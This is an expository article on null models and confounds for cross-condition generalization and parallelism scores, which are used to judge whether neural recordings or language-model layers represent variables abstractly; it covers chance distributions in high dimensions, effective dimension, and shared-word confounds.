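# Null models and confounds for cross-condition generalization scores in neural network layers

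## What the two scores measure and what "abstract" claims

Cross-condition generalization performance (CCGP) and the parallelism score (PS) describe how a group of neurons, or a layer of an artificial neural network, represents a variable. In *The Geometry of Abstraction in the Hippocampus and Prefrontal Cortex* (2020), Bernardi, Benna and colleagues developed both scores to analyse neural recordings from monkeys. Researchers now also compute them on the hidden layers of language models. They take a high score as a sign that the model represents a variable abstractly, meaning that its code for "the rules have changed", for example, stays the same when other conditions vary. That interpretation is sometimes right, but a high score can also come from chance, words shared between prompts, or structure already in the input.

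### Activity as points in a space

An artificial neural network passes its input through a stack of layers. Each layer turns the numbers it receives into a new list of numbers called an activation vector, which is a point in a space with one axis per unit in the layer. A language model has a separate activation vector for each position in the text at each layer. In a brain recording, the corresponding vector lists each neuron's firing rate over a short window of time.

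A trial is one run of the task, and a condition is one cell of the experimental design, containing many trials. For example, Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*, gave Llama and Qwen models a text game in which each line is one trial and contains a made-up word, the answer "left" or "right", and a payoff. They recorded the activation vector just before the answer. One of their eight conditions is "context 1, response left, outcome high", where the context is the hidden set of rules in force at the time. A condition's centroid is the mean of its activation vectors, and the scatter of individual trials around the centroid is the noise.

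Eight conditions can be split into two groups of four in 35 ways (there are 70 ways to choose four of the eight, but this counts each split twice). Each split, called a balanced dichotomy, defines a binary variable. A few of these variables have names, such as context or response. Most are unnamed and arbitrary, but they are useful for comparison.

To find out whether a layer carries a variable, researchers train a linear classifier on the layer's activation vectors. The classifier compares a weighted sum of the activations with a threshold, which places a flat boundary between two groups of vectors. Bernardi and colleagues, like Zeng and Wang, use a support vector machine, which picks the boundary with the widest margin between the groups.

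The two scores differ in which trials the researcher holds out for testing. For ordinary decoding accuracy, the classifier trains on some trials from all eight conditions and is tested on other trials from the same eight. Bernardi and colleagues held out five trials per condition and trained on the rest, at least ten. A good result shows that the boundary holds up against noise, but not whether it would work in a condition missing from training, because training included all eight. CCGP instead divides the data by condition. For example, a classifier might learn to tell context 1 from context 2 on rewarded trials and then be tested only on unrewarded ones.

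### The definitions

Computing CCGP for one dichotomy of eight conditions involves training the classifier on three conditions from each side and measuring its accuracy on the two left over. Any of the four conditions on each side can be left out, which gives 16 splits, and CCGP is the average accuracy across them. Bernardi and colleagues note that one could also train on one or two conditions per side. Larger training sets typically generalize better, so a CCGP value is hard to interpret without knowing how many conditions were used for training.

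PS needs no classifier, only the eight centroids. Pair each of the four conditions on one side with a different condition on the other side. Each pair gives a coding direction, the vector from one centroid to the other, scaled to length 1. Writing f(aᵢ) and f(bᵢ) for the two centroids of pair i:

vᵢ = (f(aᵢ) − f(bᵢ)) / |f(aᵢ) − f(bᵢ)|

Four coding directions form six pairs of directions. The cosine of the angle between two directions is 1 when they are parallel, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposite. Average the six cosines, repeat for all 24 ways of pairing the conditions, and keep the largest average:

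PS = max over the 24 pairings of (1/6) Σ vᵢ · vⱼ, summed over i < j

Bernardi and colleagues took the maximum over pairings because they did not want to assume that they knew the right one. The coding directions could line up better when conditions in the two contexts are paired by reward than when they are paired by picture, which may seem the more natural choice.

Alleman, Lindsey and Fusi (2024), in *Task structure and nonlinearity jointly determine learned representational geometry*, compute both scores differently. For PS, they fix the pairing by the values of the other variables and take no maximum. Their pairing is one of the 24, so on the same data their PS is never higher than the 2020 version. Their CCGP is also stricter, because the classifier trains on one setting of the other variables and has to work in all the remaining ones.

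### Four conditions in three arrangements

A smaller case, with two contexts that each have a rewarded and an unrewarded condition, shows what the scores respond to. The four centroids allow three dichotomies: context, value (rewarded or not), and the exclusive-or grouping, which puts "context 1, rewarded" with "context 2, unrewarded". The CCGP decoder now trains on one condition per side, so there are four splits, and there are two possible pairings for PS. The example assumes many units and a little noise, equal in all directions.

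Suppose first that the four centroids lie at random locations. In a high-dimensional space, any two of them can be separated from the other two, so a linear classifier decodes all three dichotomies almost perfectly. But the boundary it learns from two conditions has no relation to where the other two lie. Each test condition is as likely to fall on the wrong side as on the right one, so CCGP is 0.5 on average. The coding directions are also unrelated, so PS is near 0. The layer contains information about context, but it stores each condition separately, as a lookup table does.

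In the clustered arrangement, both conditions of context 1 lie at nearly the same point, and both conditions of context 2 lie at another. Whichever two conditions the classifier trains on, its boundary for context runs between the clusters, so CCGP is 1 and PS is close to 1. However, this arrangement does not encode value, because only noise separates the rewarded and unrewarded conditions within each context.

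The third arrangement is a square, with context along one side and value along the other. This geometry is factorized, meaning that a change of context shifts the centroid by the same vector whether or not there is a reward, and a change of value shifts it by the same vector in either context. The two coding directions for context are parallel, so PS is 1. CCGP is the average accuracy over four train-test splits. A classifier trained on the two rewarded conditions learns a boundary down the middle of the square and classifies both unrewarded conditions correctly. Training on the two unrewarded conditions works equally well. The other two splits train on diagonally opposite corners, and the boundary is then the other diagonal, which passes through both test conditions, so accuracy is at chance. The average of 1, 1, 0.5 and 0.5 is 0.75, the value Bernardi and colleagues give for this case.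 They give 0 for the exclusive-or grouping, because every boundary the classifier can learn puts both test conditions on the wrong side.

| Arrangement | Dichotomy | Decoding accuracy | CCGP | PS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | any of the three | near 1 | 0.5 on average | near 0 |
| Clustered by context | context | near 1 | 1 | near 1 |
| Clustered by context | value | 0.5 | 0.25 | near 0 |
| Square | context or value | near 1 | 0.75 | 1 |
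| Square | exclusive-or | 0.5 | 0 | −1 |

The 0.25 follows from the same counting: the classifier guesses on two of the splits, and on the other two it learns the clusters and gets value backwards. Guessing gives 0.5, but scores can fall well below that, and in practice some do. *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization* (2026) gives such scores their own colour in its figures and calls them "inverted axis generalization". An ideal arrangement can also score below 1, but the 0.75 arises because there are only four points. With eight conditions at the corners of a cube, a dichotomy that separates two opposite faces gets a CCGP of 1 on every one of the 16 splits.

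Real data rarely form a perfect square. When the corners are moved out of their common plane by a moderate amount, the exclusive-or grouping also becomes decodable, while CCGP for context and value stays high. In simulations, Bernardi and colleagues found a surprisingly wide range of distortions that allow both.

### What the monkeys' neurons showed

On each trial a monkey saw one of four fractal images and had to either release a button or keep holding it. For two of the images, a correct answer earned a drop of liquid. For the other two, it earned no liquid but avoided a time-out and a repeat of the trial. After 50 to 70 trials the rules changed without warning. The correct action reversed for every image, and the reward changed for two of the four. Each set of rules is a context, and four images in two contexts make eight conditions, which differ in context, value and action.

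Once the monkeys had seen the new rules applied to one or more images, they answered above chance on images they had not yet seen under those rules, so they were not just relearning the images one by one. This suggests that the monkeys keep track of context, but it does not prove it. Bernardi and colleagues point out that a large lookup table of all possible trial sequences would allow the same inference without any explicit knowledge of context. The team therefore examined the neurons to find out whether they represented context and in what form. Stefano Fusi, one of the study's senior authors, says in the Simons Foundation's *Geometrical Thinking Offers a Window Into Computation*, "We really care about the format in which this information is represented."

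The team recorded 1,378 neurons in two animals: 629 in the hippocampus, 414 in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex and 335 in the anterior cingulate cortex. In the 900 milliseconds that began shortly after an image appeared, a linear classifier could decode context from the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex with an accuracy of about 0.9, but CCGP for context was at chance. In the anterior cingulate cortex, in the window before the response to the image began, decoding accuracy for context was also about 0.9, but CCGP was about 0.8. Decoding accuracy doesn't distinguish the two cases, although a rule learned on some conditions carries over to the rest only in the second.

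That gap is the best reason to use the scores. Decoding accuracy was a poor guide in these data because nearly every dichotomy could be decoded. After the image appeared, accuracy averaged over all 35 dichotomies, including groupings with no name, was 0.88 or 0.89 in each of the three areas. CCGP was far more selective. Before the image appeared, only a few dichotomies had CCGP above chance, and context and value scored highest in all three areas. CCGP for the previous trial's action was above chance in the two prefrontal areas but not in the hippocampus, although a classifier could decode the action there too.

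Bernardi and colleagues also tested the scores on a case where they knew which variables should stand out. They trained a network with two hidden layers to classify handwritten digits from 1 to 8 by parity (odd or even) and magnitude (larger than 4 or not). The eight digits were the eight conditions. In the second hidden layer, all 35 dichotomies were decodable with an accuracy close to 1, but only the two trained dichotomies, parity and magnitude, had a CCGP significantly different from that of a random arrangement. These two also had the highest PS.

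The link between CCGP and behaviour is less secure. When the monkeys made mistakes, CCGP for context was significantly lower than on correct trials in all three areas, by 0.107 in the hippocampus, 0.069 in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex and 0.065 in the anterior cingulate cortex. Decoding accuracy also fell, by 0.069, 0.063 and 0.053, but these drops were not significant because the estimates are about three times as noisy as those for CCGP. In the two prefrontal areas, the drops in decoding accuracy are nearly as large as the drops in CCGP. A significant result next to a non-significant one does not establish a difference between the two, so these figures do not show whether CCGP follows behaviour more closely than decoding accuracy does, or whether performance depends on the format of the information rather than its mere presence.

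### Why parallel directions are not enough

PS and CCGP measure different things, so one is not a stand-in for the other, even though they mostly rose and fell together in the monkey data and PS takes much less computation. PS depends only on the directions between centroids. It ignores how far apart the centroids are, where the pairs lie relative to each other, and the shape of the noise.

If the two training conditions are far apart and the two test conditions are close together, the four centroids form a trapezoid. The coding directions can still be exactly parallel, with a PS of 1. For example, the training centroids could be at −5 and +5 along the coding direction and the test centroids at −0.2 and +0.2, with a noise standard deviation of 1. The boundary at 0 is correct, but the classifier gets only about 58 percent of the test trials right because the noise is large relative to the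 distance between the test centroids.

The positions of the centroids can lower CCGP more. Suppose a change of context shifts the centroid by (2, 0) and a change of value shifts it by (3, 1). The centroids for context 1 are then (−1, 0) without reward and (2, 1) with it, and those for context 2 are (1, 0) and (4, 1). They form a parallelogram, so the geometry is perfectly factorized and PS is 1, its maximum, for both context and value. With little noise, a linear classifier trained on all four conditions decodes context without error. A classifier trained on only the two unrewarded conditions puts its boundary at 0 on the first axis. Both rewarded conditions lie to the right of it, so the classifier assigns both to context 2 and scores 0.5. Training on the two rewarded conditions also gives 0.5, and the two splits that train on diagonally opposite conditions score 0. CCGP for context, the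 average over the four splits, is only 0.25 because the two coding directions are far from perpendicular, so a change in value can move a centroid across the context boundary.

The shape of the noise matters because a classifier trained on individual trials has to fit the whole cloud around each centroid. If the clouds are long and thin and lie at an angle to the coding direction, the widest-margin boundary tilts to accommodate them and may then fail in other conditions. Bernardi and colleagues raise all three problems. They conclude that high PS for several variables at once favours generalization if the noise is well behaved, and that CCGP will also be high if the noise is equal in all directions and the coding directions of different variables are roughly perpendicular. Anyone who reports PS alone is assuming that those conditions hold.

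### From a score to a claim

Bernardi and colleagues define a variable as being in an abstract format when its CCGP differs significantly from what conditions at random locations would give. "Abstract" in this sense means only that one linear rule can read out the variable's value, even in conditions the rule was not trained on. It does not imply anything about how the arrangement of conditions arose or whether the animal uses it. The left-out conditions are also new only to the classifier, since the monkeys had met all eight many times. Bernardi and colleagues state that they assume this kind of generalization is a good proxy for generalization to situations that are new to the subject.

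Work on language models tends to want more. Zeng and Wang offer the geometry as a criterion for telling structural inference from rote association, which is a claim about what the model has worked out. To get there from a score above the null takes four premises:

1. The score is higher than randomly placed conditions would give.
2. It does not come from surface cues, meaning properties of the text itself, such as a word, a template or a length, that go with the label.
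3. The training and test conditions share nothing else that carries the label.
4. The network built the arrangement and did not inherit it from its input.

The operational definition includes only the comparison with random placement, so a layer can fail on every other count and still have the variable in an abstract format. Suppose that every prompt for context 1 contains the word "Monday" and every prompt for context 2 contains "Friday". If a classifier trained on six conditions picks up the difference between these words, it will sort the remaining two conditions perfectly. One linear rule then works for all eight conditions, as the definition requires, even though the model may not have inferred anything.

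High scores could arise by chance because there are only eight conditions and PS takes the best of 24 ways to pair conditions across the two classes. To rule this out, Bernardi and colleagues compared their scores with those from shuffled trials and from randomly placed centroids.

The study controlled for the obvious surface cues. The same four images appeared in both contexts, so no image revealed the context. A coloured frame marked the context on a tenth of the trials, but the analysis excluded those trials. Other shared properties are harder to remove. According to the study, trials of context 1 have in common only that they tend to come before and after other trials of context 1. Any signal that drifts slowly over a few dozen trials will therefore take similar values across the conditions of one block, and it will correlate with the context label unless the contexts alternate often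 enough for the drift to average out. The monkeys went through many context switches in each experiment, which helps. For a language model, the earlier trials are written out in the prompt, so the history that defines the context is part of the input.

Inheritance is less of a concern for the digit network, because the pixel images had no structure beyond accidental likenesses, such as that between a 1 and a 7. When the input does have structure, much of it can survive training. Alleman and colleagues trained networks with one hidden layer to sort four clusters of inputs into two classes, and varied only the activation function, the rule that turns a unit's summed input into its output. With Tanh, which levels off at both ends, the hidden layer took on the geometry of the labels, and PS and CCGP for the trained dichotomy were high. With ReLU, which sets negative values to zero and passes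 positive ones unchanged, the layer kept much more of the input's geometry. They then varied how well a linear boundary could separate the two classes in the input, and the ReLU networks kept strong traces of the input's structure at every setting. These networks are very small, and how far the contrast between the two functions extends to a transformer with dozens of layers is an open question. But they show that successful training on a variable need not erase the input's structure, so a score from a hidden layer is hard to interpret without the same score from the input.

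## How randomly placed conditions can score above chance

Randomly placed conditions have a CCGP of 0.5 on average, but a single random arrangement can score much higher on a particular dichotomy, especially when there is little noise. PS can also be high by chance if the centroids vary along only a few directions.

### Decoding accuracy is high by default

Points are in general position when no three of them lie on a line, no four on a plane, and so on. Randomly placed points practically always are. In a space of at least n − 1 dimensions, a linear classifier can separate n such points under every possible labelling. On a sheet of paper, for example, a straight line can cut off any corner of a triangle from the other two. In general, the classifier needs weights w and an offset b such that

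w · xᵢ + b = yᵢ for every point xᵢ

where yᵢ is +1 for one group and −1 for the other. That makes n equations with at least n unknowns, and general position guarantees a solution whatever the labels are.

A linear classifier can produce all 256 two-class labellings of eight points in seven dimensions but only 128 in three, according to a formula that Thomas Cover published in 1965. Layers of language models have thousands of units, so a linear classifier can decode all 35 balanced dichotomies almost perfectly from eight unstructured centroids when the noise is small.

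Zeng and Wang report decoding accuracy alongside CCGP and PS, partly to rule out that the abstract structure is an artefact of high-dimensional space. Decoding accuracy can't rule this out, because randomly placed conditions also give high accuracy. It does show how much of a variable's information is available to a linear classifier, which helps in interpreting a low CCGP.

### Why chance CCGP scatters so widely

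Take four conditions, with centroids a₁ and a₂ on one side of a dichotomy and b₁ and b₂ on the other. Measure them from their common origin, and suppose that they have equal lengths and random directions. A classifier trained on a₁ and b₁ puts its boundary through the origin, at right angles to a₁ − b₁. The test conditions, a₂ and b₂, are each equally likely to fall on either side of it. If the noise is small, all trials of a condition fall on the same side as its centroid. Accuracy on this split is therefore 1 a quarter of the time, 0.5 half the time and 0 a quarter of the time. (If the lengths vary as they do for normally distributed coordinates, the boundary misses the origin and the two test conditions land on the same side more often. A perfect split then happens about one time in five.)

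Averaging CCGP over splits reduces its scatter less than it would if the splits were independent. *A neural mechanism for online discovery of latent contexts* uses a version of CCGP that trains on one stimulus condition in each context, tests on the other, then swaps the two and averages the scores. The study gives chance as 0.5, which is right for the mean. But both splits depend on the same four inner products. When the centroids have equal length, the classifier gets all four tests right if the products within each side, a₁ · a₂ and b₁ · b₂, are both larger than the products across sides, a₁ · b₂ and b₁ · a₂. If the centroids are also random and the layer has many units, the four products are nearly independent. The layer then gets a perfect CCGP one time in six and a CCGP of 0 equally often, and the standard deviation is 0.32. The study computes one score for each random seed, so averaging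 over separately trained networks can reduce this scatter, but that isn't possible for someone who studies a single pretrained language model.

Eight conditions allow 16 splits, but those splits share most of their training conditions. The chance distribution can be calculated when there are many units, the condition vectors have equal lengths and noise is negligible. In that limit, the classifier with the widest margin assigns a test condition to the side with the nearer training mean. The sign of a sum of inner products determines whether this assignment is correct. If the sums for two tests have correlation r, the covariance of their outcomes is arcsin(r)/(2π). Summing these covariances over all 32 tests (two in each of 16 splits) gives a standard deviation of 0.19 for CCGP, compared with about 0.09 if the splits were independent. The range within two standard deviations of the mean is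 therefore 0.12 to 0.88.

That result does not depend on the number of units. Along any one direction, let s be the standard deviation of the centroids and σ the standard deviation of the noise. The test depends only on positions along the direction perpendicular to the boundary. A held-out centroid lands at a random position along it with spread s, and its trials scatter around the centroid with spread σ. The number of other directions in the layer therefore doesn't change the fraction of trials on the correct side. The table extends the calculation to different values of s/σ, assuming that noise is equal in all directions and that there are enough training trials to locate the centroids accurately.

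| s/σ | Decoding accuracy, 100 units | Decoding accuracy, 4,096 units | Standard deviation of chance CCGP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.64 | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| 0.3 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.13 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.18 |
| noise negligible | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.19 |

A wider layer makes decoding easier because the distances between centroids grow with the number of directions, but it does not make a high CCGP less likely to occur by chance. A value of 0.8 is 15 standard deviations above chance in the first row and fewer than two in the last. The CCGP of about 0.8 for context in the monkeys' anterior cingulate cortex therefore means little without its noise level. Bernardi and colleagues compared it with random geometries that kept the shape of the recorded noise.

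Language models are more exposed to this problem than brains. A neuron fires differently each time an animal sees the same picture, but a model that processes the same text twice produces essentially the same activation vector, so all the scatter within a condition comes from differences between its prompts. If those prompts hardly differ, σ is small and chance CCGP has nearly its full spread. Adding more prompts of the same kind doesn't reduce this spread, because it comes from the random positions of the eight centroids.

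Random placement produces scores below 0.5 as often as scores above it. However, a low score that persists in an average over many arrangements suggests structure. Zeng and Wang found a mean CCGP of 0.29 for context in the lower layers of their base models. One random arrangement could easily score that low, but this is a mean across models, and the task used newly drawn made-up words in every session, so chance deviations should largely average out.

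A likely cause is that the lower layers already encode the made-up word strongly. Each of the four words appears once in each context. Suppose that the two conditions sharing a word nearly coincide, and that the small shifts between contexts point in unrelated directions. In 12 of the 16 splits, the held-out conditions have different words, so each nearly coincides with a training condition that has the opposite context label, and the classifier misclassifies both. In the other four splits, the held-out conditions share a word, and the classifier gets one of them right. CCGP would then be 0.125. Weaker clustering by word would give values between 0.125 and 0.5.

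### Cosines between random directions

Chance PS shrinks as dimensions are added, unlike chance CCGP. Take two random unit vectors in d dimensions and rotate the axes so that the first vector points along axis 1. The cosine between them is then the first coordinate of the second vector. The squares of the second vector's d coordinates add up to 1 and all have the same average, so each averages 1/d. Since the cosine has mean 0, its standard deviation is 1/√d. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026), a textbook, makes the same argument by treating the first vector as the north pole of a high-dimensional sphere, where nearly all of the surface lies close to the equator.

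At a width of 4,096, the standard deviation of a single cosine is 0.016. *On the distribution of angles between the N shortest vectors* (2010) shows that the angles between several random directions, suitably rescaled, behave like independent normal variables as the dimension grows. PS averages six cosines, so for a fixed pairing of conditions its standard deviation is about 1/√(6d), or 0.006 at this width. If the centroids varied equally along all 4,096 directions, a PS of even 0.1 could not be due to chance.

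They rarely do. What counts is the effective dimension, and for cosines it has a simple formula. Let λ₁, λ₂, … be the variances of the centroids along their principal directions. Then

D = (Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ²

and the standard deviation of a random cosine is approximately 1/√D. If all variances are equal, D is the width of the layer. If one direction out of 4,096 carries 30 percent of the variance and the others share the rest equally, D is only 11, and the standard deviation rises from 0.016 to 0.30. At an effective dimension of 10, it is 0.32.

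*ParaGeo* (2026) reports such concentration in paralinguistic variation, which covers features of speech other than the words, such as tone of voice. In its raw decomposition, 16 directions capture 61.8 percent of the residual variance. By the formula, the effective dimension of that data cannot exceed 42, so a single random cosine would have a standard deviation of at least 0.15. The null distribution also need not be centred on 0. When the researchers shuffled the labels within each sentence, the mean cosine in their projected data still averaged 0.017. This offset doesn't matter for their observed value of 0.285, but it would for a weak effect.

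Effective dimension can also differ between layers of the same model. *Neural Representational Geometry of Concepts in Large Language Models* finds that geometric properties of concept categories vary across the layers of Llama 3 8B. The chance level for PS at one layer may therefore not hold at the next.

The effective dimension D also affects CCGP, through s/σ. For a given total variance of the centroids, s² along the directions a classifier uses is about that total divided by D. In the first row of the table at a width of 4,096, s/σ is 0.1. If the same total variance were confined to an effective dimension of 10, s/σ would rise to 2, and the standard deviation of chance CCGP would rise from 0.02 to roughly 0.17. Width is therefore a poor guide to the spread of chance CCGP, which depends on the effective dimension.

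This complicates comparisons between layers even when both scores are well above chance. *How the Brain and AI Reuse Old Knowledge in New Situations* (John, 2026) describes a theory by Albert Wakhloo, William Slatton and SueYeon Chung in which four geometric properties determine how well a neural code generalizes. These include the number of independent directions that the activity spans and how well signals separate from noise. Two codes can generalize equally well for different reasons, and lower-dimensional codes have the advantage when training examples are scarce. If CCGP rises from one layer to the next, the reason may be that the layer's activity is lower-dimensional, without any change specific to the variable.

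Preprocessing can remove some of the imbalance. Bernardi and colleagues rescale each neuron to the same variance, which stops a few very active neurons from dominating the cosines. Rescaling does not help when the dominant direction is a pattern spread over many units, because each of those units may have an ordinary variance.

### What the best pairing adds

The original PS takes the best of 24 pairings, which pushes chance PS above 0. Write uᵢ for the coding vector of pair i before it is scaled to length 1, so uᵢ = aᵢ − bᵢ, where bᵢ is whichever centroid has been paired with aᵢ. Changing the pairing changes the four vectors but not their sum, because that is always the sum of the a's minus the sum of the b's. Call it S. Expanding its squared length gives

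Σ uᵢ · uⱼ (over i < j) = ½ (|S|² − Σ |uᵢ|²)

Since S is fixed, the total agreement between coding vectors is largest for the pairing with the smallest sum of squared lengths. In many dimensions, random coding vectors have nearly equal lengths, so scaling them to length 1 hardly affects which pairing scores highest. Taking the maximum over pairings therefore effectively matches each condition with a near neighbour across the dichotomy, and such a matching always exists, even among random points.

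For four conditions, which have two pairings, chance PS averages 1/√(2πD), or about 0.40/√D. For eight conditions, the calculated average is roughly 0.27/√D, with a standard deviation of 0.39/√D. The average is lower for eight conditions because each pairing's score is a mean of six cosines and varies less, so taking the maximum raises it less, even though there are more pairings to choose from. With eight conditions, the upward shift is a negligible 0.004 at D = 4,096, but roughly 0.09 at D = 10, where the standard deviation is about 0.12. Alleman and colleagues fix the pairing in advance, so their version of PS has no such shift.

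The effect is extreme when one direction dominates completely, as when eight centroids lie on a line. Each of the four coding directions then points left or right, and PS is 1 if they all point the same way. With a fixed pairing and a random order of the centroids, this happens one time in eight. With the best pairing, it happens for 14 of the 35 dichotomies in any order, because each condition on one side of the dichotomy only has to be paired with a different condition further along the line. The average PS over all 35 dichotomies is then 0.39.

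A linear classifier can decode only one of those 14 dichotomies, the split between the four leftmost centroids and the four rightmost. The other 13 have perfectly parallel coding directions, but no single linear boundary can separate their two sides. A high PS from a layer with a very dominant direction should therefore be reported with CCGP, and both scores should be compared with a null that has the same dominant direction.

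### Right angles that random vectors reproduce

High-dimensional chance has already caused problems in work on language models, though these involved right angles rather than parallel lines. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) studied how Gemma 2B and Llama 3 8B represent categories such as "animal" and "mammal". They used the models' unembedding vectors. A model has one for every token (a word or piece of a word) and uses it to calculate how likely that token is to come next. The categories came from WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy.

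Park and colleagues estimated a vector for each category from the unembeddings of its words. They found that the vector for a parent category is nearly perpendicular to the difference between child and parent, so "animal" is perpendicular to "mammal" minus "animal". They took this as a sign that the model encodes the hierarchy geometrically. Before measuring any angles, they whitened the vectors, which means subtracting the mean and rescaling until the vocabulary has the same variance in every direction:

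g(y) = Cov(γ)^(−1/2) (γ(y) − E[γ])

where γ(y) is the unembedding vector of token y.

Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues challenged the finding in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*. They ran the original code on new word lists. "Joy" and "sadness" were nearly perpendicular, although one would expect opposites to point in opposite directions. Five nonsense categories, each containing about a hundred unrelated objects, were also nearly perpendicular. The pattern also remained when they replaced the trained unembeddings with random ones.

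The critique's explanation starts with a vocabulary that has no more tokens than the space has dimensions. Whitening can then make all the token vectors exactly perpendicular, and any invented hierarchy will show the reported right angles. For example, if the first three letters of the alphabet are called "bleggs", the letter a is called a "lant", and the vector for "blegg" is the average of its three letter vectors, then "blegg" is exactly perpendicular to "lant" minus "blegg". (The critique uses the sum instead of the average, which makes this relation fail. The scaling used by Park and colleagues requires the average.) Gemma 2B has about 256,000 tokens in 2,048 dimensions, so the result no longer holds exactly, but random vectors in that space have cosines of only about 0.02.

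The version Park and colleagues published at ICLR in 2025 contains several controls for this objection. One replaces the parent with a randomly chosen category, and the cosine moves far from 0. That control is weak because the change would be expected by chance in high dimensions, where subtracting an unrelated vector of similar length and comparing the result with that same vector gives a cosine of about −0.7.

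Another control shuffles the unembeddings among the words. The right angles remain, which agrees with what Golechha and colleagues found for nonsense categories. This happens regardless of what the words mean, because the words for "mammal" are a subset of the words for "animal". If the word vectors are random, perpendicular and equal in length, and each category vector is the average of its words' vectors, then the inner product of the child's average with the parent's average equals the squared length of the parent's average. The difference between child and parent is therefore perpendicular to the parent.

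For a more informative control, Park and colleagues reduced this overlap by drawing a separate random 70 percent of the words for each category and estimating the vectors again. With shuffled unembeddings, the right angles disappeared, and the paper reports cosines of about −0.2. The same simple model predicts this change, because 30 percent of the child's words are now missing from the parent's sample. For a child category half the size of its parent, the predicted cosine is −0.24. With the real unembeddings, the cosines stayed close to 0. Park and colleagues also estimated category vectors from 70 percent of the words and tested them on the remaining 30 percent. The projections of held-out words onto their category's vector were close to the predicted value of 1 with the real unembeddings and close to 0 with the shuffled ones.

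As the critics say, the right angles alone show very little, but the unembeddings do contain category structure that random vectors lack. The test that revealed this structure is similar to CCGP in that it checks whether a direction estimated from some members of a group works for others.

Scoring higher than random vectors does not show where the structure comes from. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, derive a hierarchical geometry from how often words appear near each other in text. They find it both in Gemma 2B's unembeddings and in word2vec, a simpler method that gives each word one fixed vector. On their account, the geometry is real but need not reflect any mechanism in the model that is specific to hierarchies.

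The same caution applies to hidden layers. Zeng and Wang describe the representations in sessions with successful inference as "orthogonal, disentangled manifolds". If the effective dimension is high, the coding directions for two variables will be nearly perpendicular whether or not the model has organized them. Parallel coding directions for one variable are much less likely to arise by chance, so PS is better evidence of organization than the angle between two variables' coding directions.

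Whitening can also destroy the structure that PS and CCGP measure. If a researcher whitens eight centroids using the covariance of those same eight points, every centroid ends up at the same distance from every other, unless the centroids lie exactly in a space of fewer than seven dimensions. All coding directions from separate pairs are then perpendicular, so PS is 0 for all 35 dichotomies and CCGP is at chance. Even a nearly perfect cube, where context, response and outcome each had parallel coding directions, would get these scores, because whitening magnifies its small irregularities until they are as large as its sides.

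## How shared words and templates produce parallel geometry

A layer can score far higher than randomly placed conditions would, even if it encodes only the words of the prompt. If a particular word marks each value of a variable, replacing that word shifts the prompt's vector in the same direction in every condition. Parallel shifts like these raise both PS and CCGP, whatever causes them.

### A sum of word vectors can score perfectly

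Suppose that a layer represents a prompt by adding up one fixed vector for each word. The sum ignores word order and involves no inference. All prompts share a template, whose words add up to t. One further word carries variable A, and another carries variable B. The vector of a prompt is then

h(a, b) = t + e(a) + e(b)

where e(a) and e(b) are the vectors of the two words. The coding direction for A, with B held at b, is

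h(a₁, b) − h(a₀, b) = e(a₁) − e(a₀)

The template and the other word cancel out. The coding direction is the same for every b, so PS is exactly 1.

Here are four short prompts with two-dimensional word vectors and no template:

| | tea (1, 0) | coffee (1, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| **Monday (1, 2)** | (2, 2) | (2, 4) |
| **Friday (5, 2)** | (6, 2) | (6, 4) |

Going from Monday to Friday adds (4, 0) with either drink, and going from tea to coffee adds (0, 2) on either day. The prompts therefore form a rectangle, and PS is 1 for both variables. A classifier trained on the two tea prompts puts its day boundary at 4 on the first axis, which also sorts the coffee prompts correctly. Training on diagonally opposite prompts tilts the boundary, but the rectangle is wide enough that both test prompts still fall on the correct side, so CCGP for the day is 1. CCGP for the drink is only 0.5 because the same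 tilted boundaries misclassify both test prompts.

That loss disappears with eight conditions. If the prompts also vary between "hot" and "iced", and switching between these words causes a shift at right angles to the other two, the prompts form a box. CCGP is then 1 for all three variables, as with the cube, whatever the lengths of the sides, because the widest-margin boundary always lies halfway between two opposite faces.

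None of this depends on what the words mean. Made-up words with random vectors also give a PS of 1. Their CCGP will usually be close to 1 as well, because their shifts are nearly perpendicular in a space with many dimensions. Comparing the scores with those from randomly placed conditions can't reveal the problem, because random placement removes the effect of shared words along with any abstract structure.

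### Different words for the same value

The conditions don't even have to share a word. Suppose that each of eight conditions has its own word, a weekday in context 1 and a month in context 2, and that nothing else differs. No test word then occurs in training. But words with similar uses tend to have similar vectors, so each weekday's vector is the weekday average plus a deviation of its own, and likewise for the months. Let δ be the difference between the two averages and s the typical length of a deviation. If the deviations point in unrelated directions,

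PS ≈ |δ|² / (|δ|² + 2s²)

PS is 0.67 if words deviate from their group's average by half the distance between the two averages, and 0.33 if they deviate by the full distance. CCGP falls much less, because a new word's deviation is nearly perpendicular to the direction the classifier uses. Even with deviations equal to the full distance, CCGP stays above 0.99 if they are spread evenly over a hundred directions and there is little noise. Synonyms have the same effect, so replacing "buy" with "purchase" in some prompts removes the repeated word but leaves most of the shift.

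Computational linguists encountered both forms of the problem a decade ago, when they trained classifiers to decide from the vectors of two words whether the second was a hypernym (a broader term) of the first, as "animal" is of "dog". *Improving Hypernymy Detection with an Integrated Path-based and Distributional Method* (2016) explains that such classifiers tend to memorize individual words instead of learning how the two words are related. After training on (dog, animal), (cat, animal) and (cow, animal), all labelled as positive, a classifier may accept any pair that ends in "animal". Levy and colleagues had named this "lexical memorization" in 2015. *HyperLex* (2016) reports that regression models gave high scores even to (plant, animal).

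For a linear classifier on the two vectors x and y, the reason is the same additivity as before. Its score is

w₁ · x + w₂ · y + b

so replacing "dog" with "plant" changes the score by the same amount whatever the second word is. The classifier can learn that "animal" is often a hypernym, but it has no term for the relation between the two words.

Levy and colleagues proposed separate vocabularies for training and testing. In *HyperLex*, most of the regression models did no better than untrained methods under such a split. However, separate vocabularies do not solve the weekday problem. *Hypernyms under Siege* (2016) suggests that classifiers may learn which regions of the vector space contain typical hypernyms. In one benchmark, "device" is in the training set and "appliance", which has a similar vector, is in the test set.

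### Other surface cues

Any property of the text that affects the activations and goes with the label can take the place of the word.

| Cue | Example | What prompts with the label have in common |
|---|---|---|
| Template | One context uses questions, the other commands | The words and word order of the frame |
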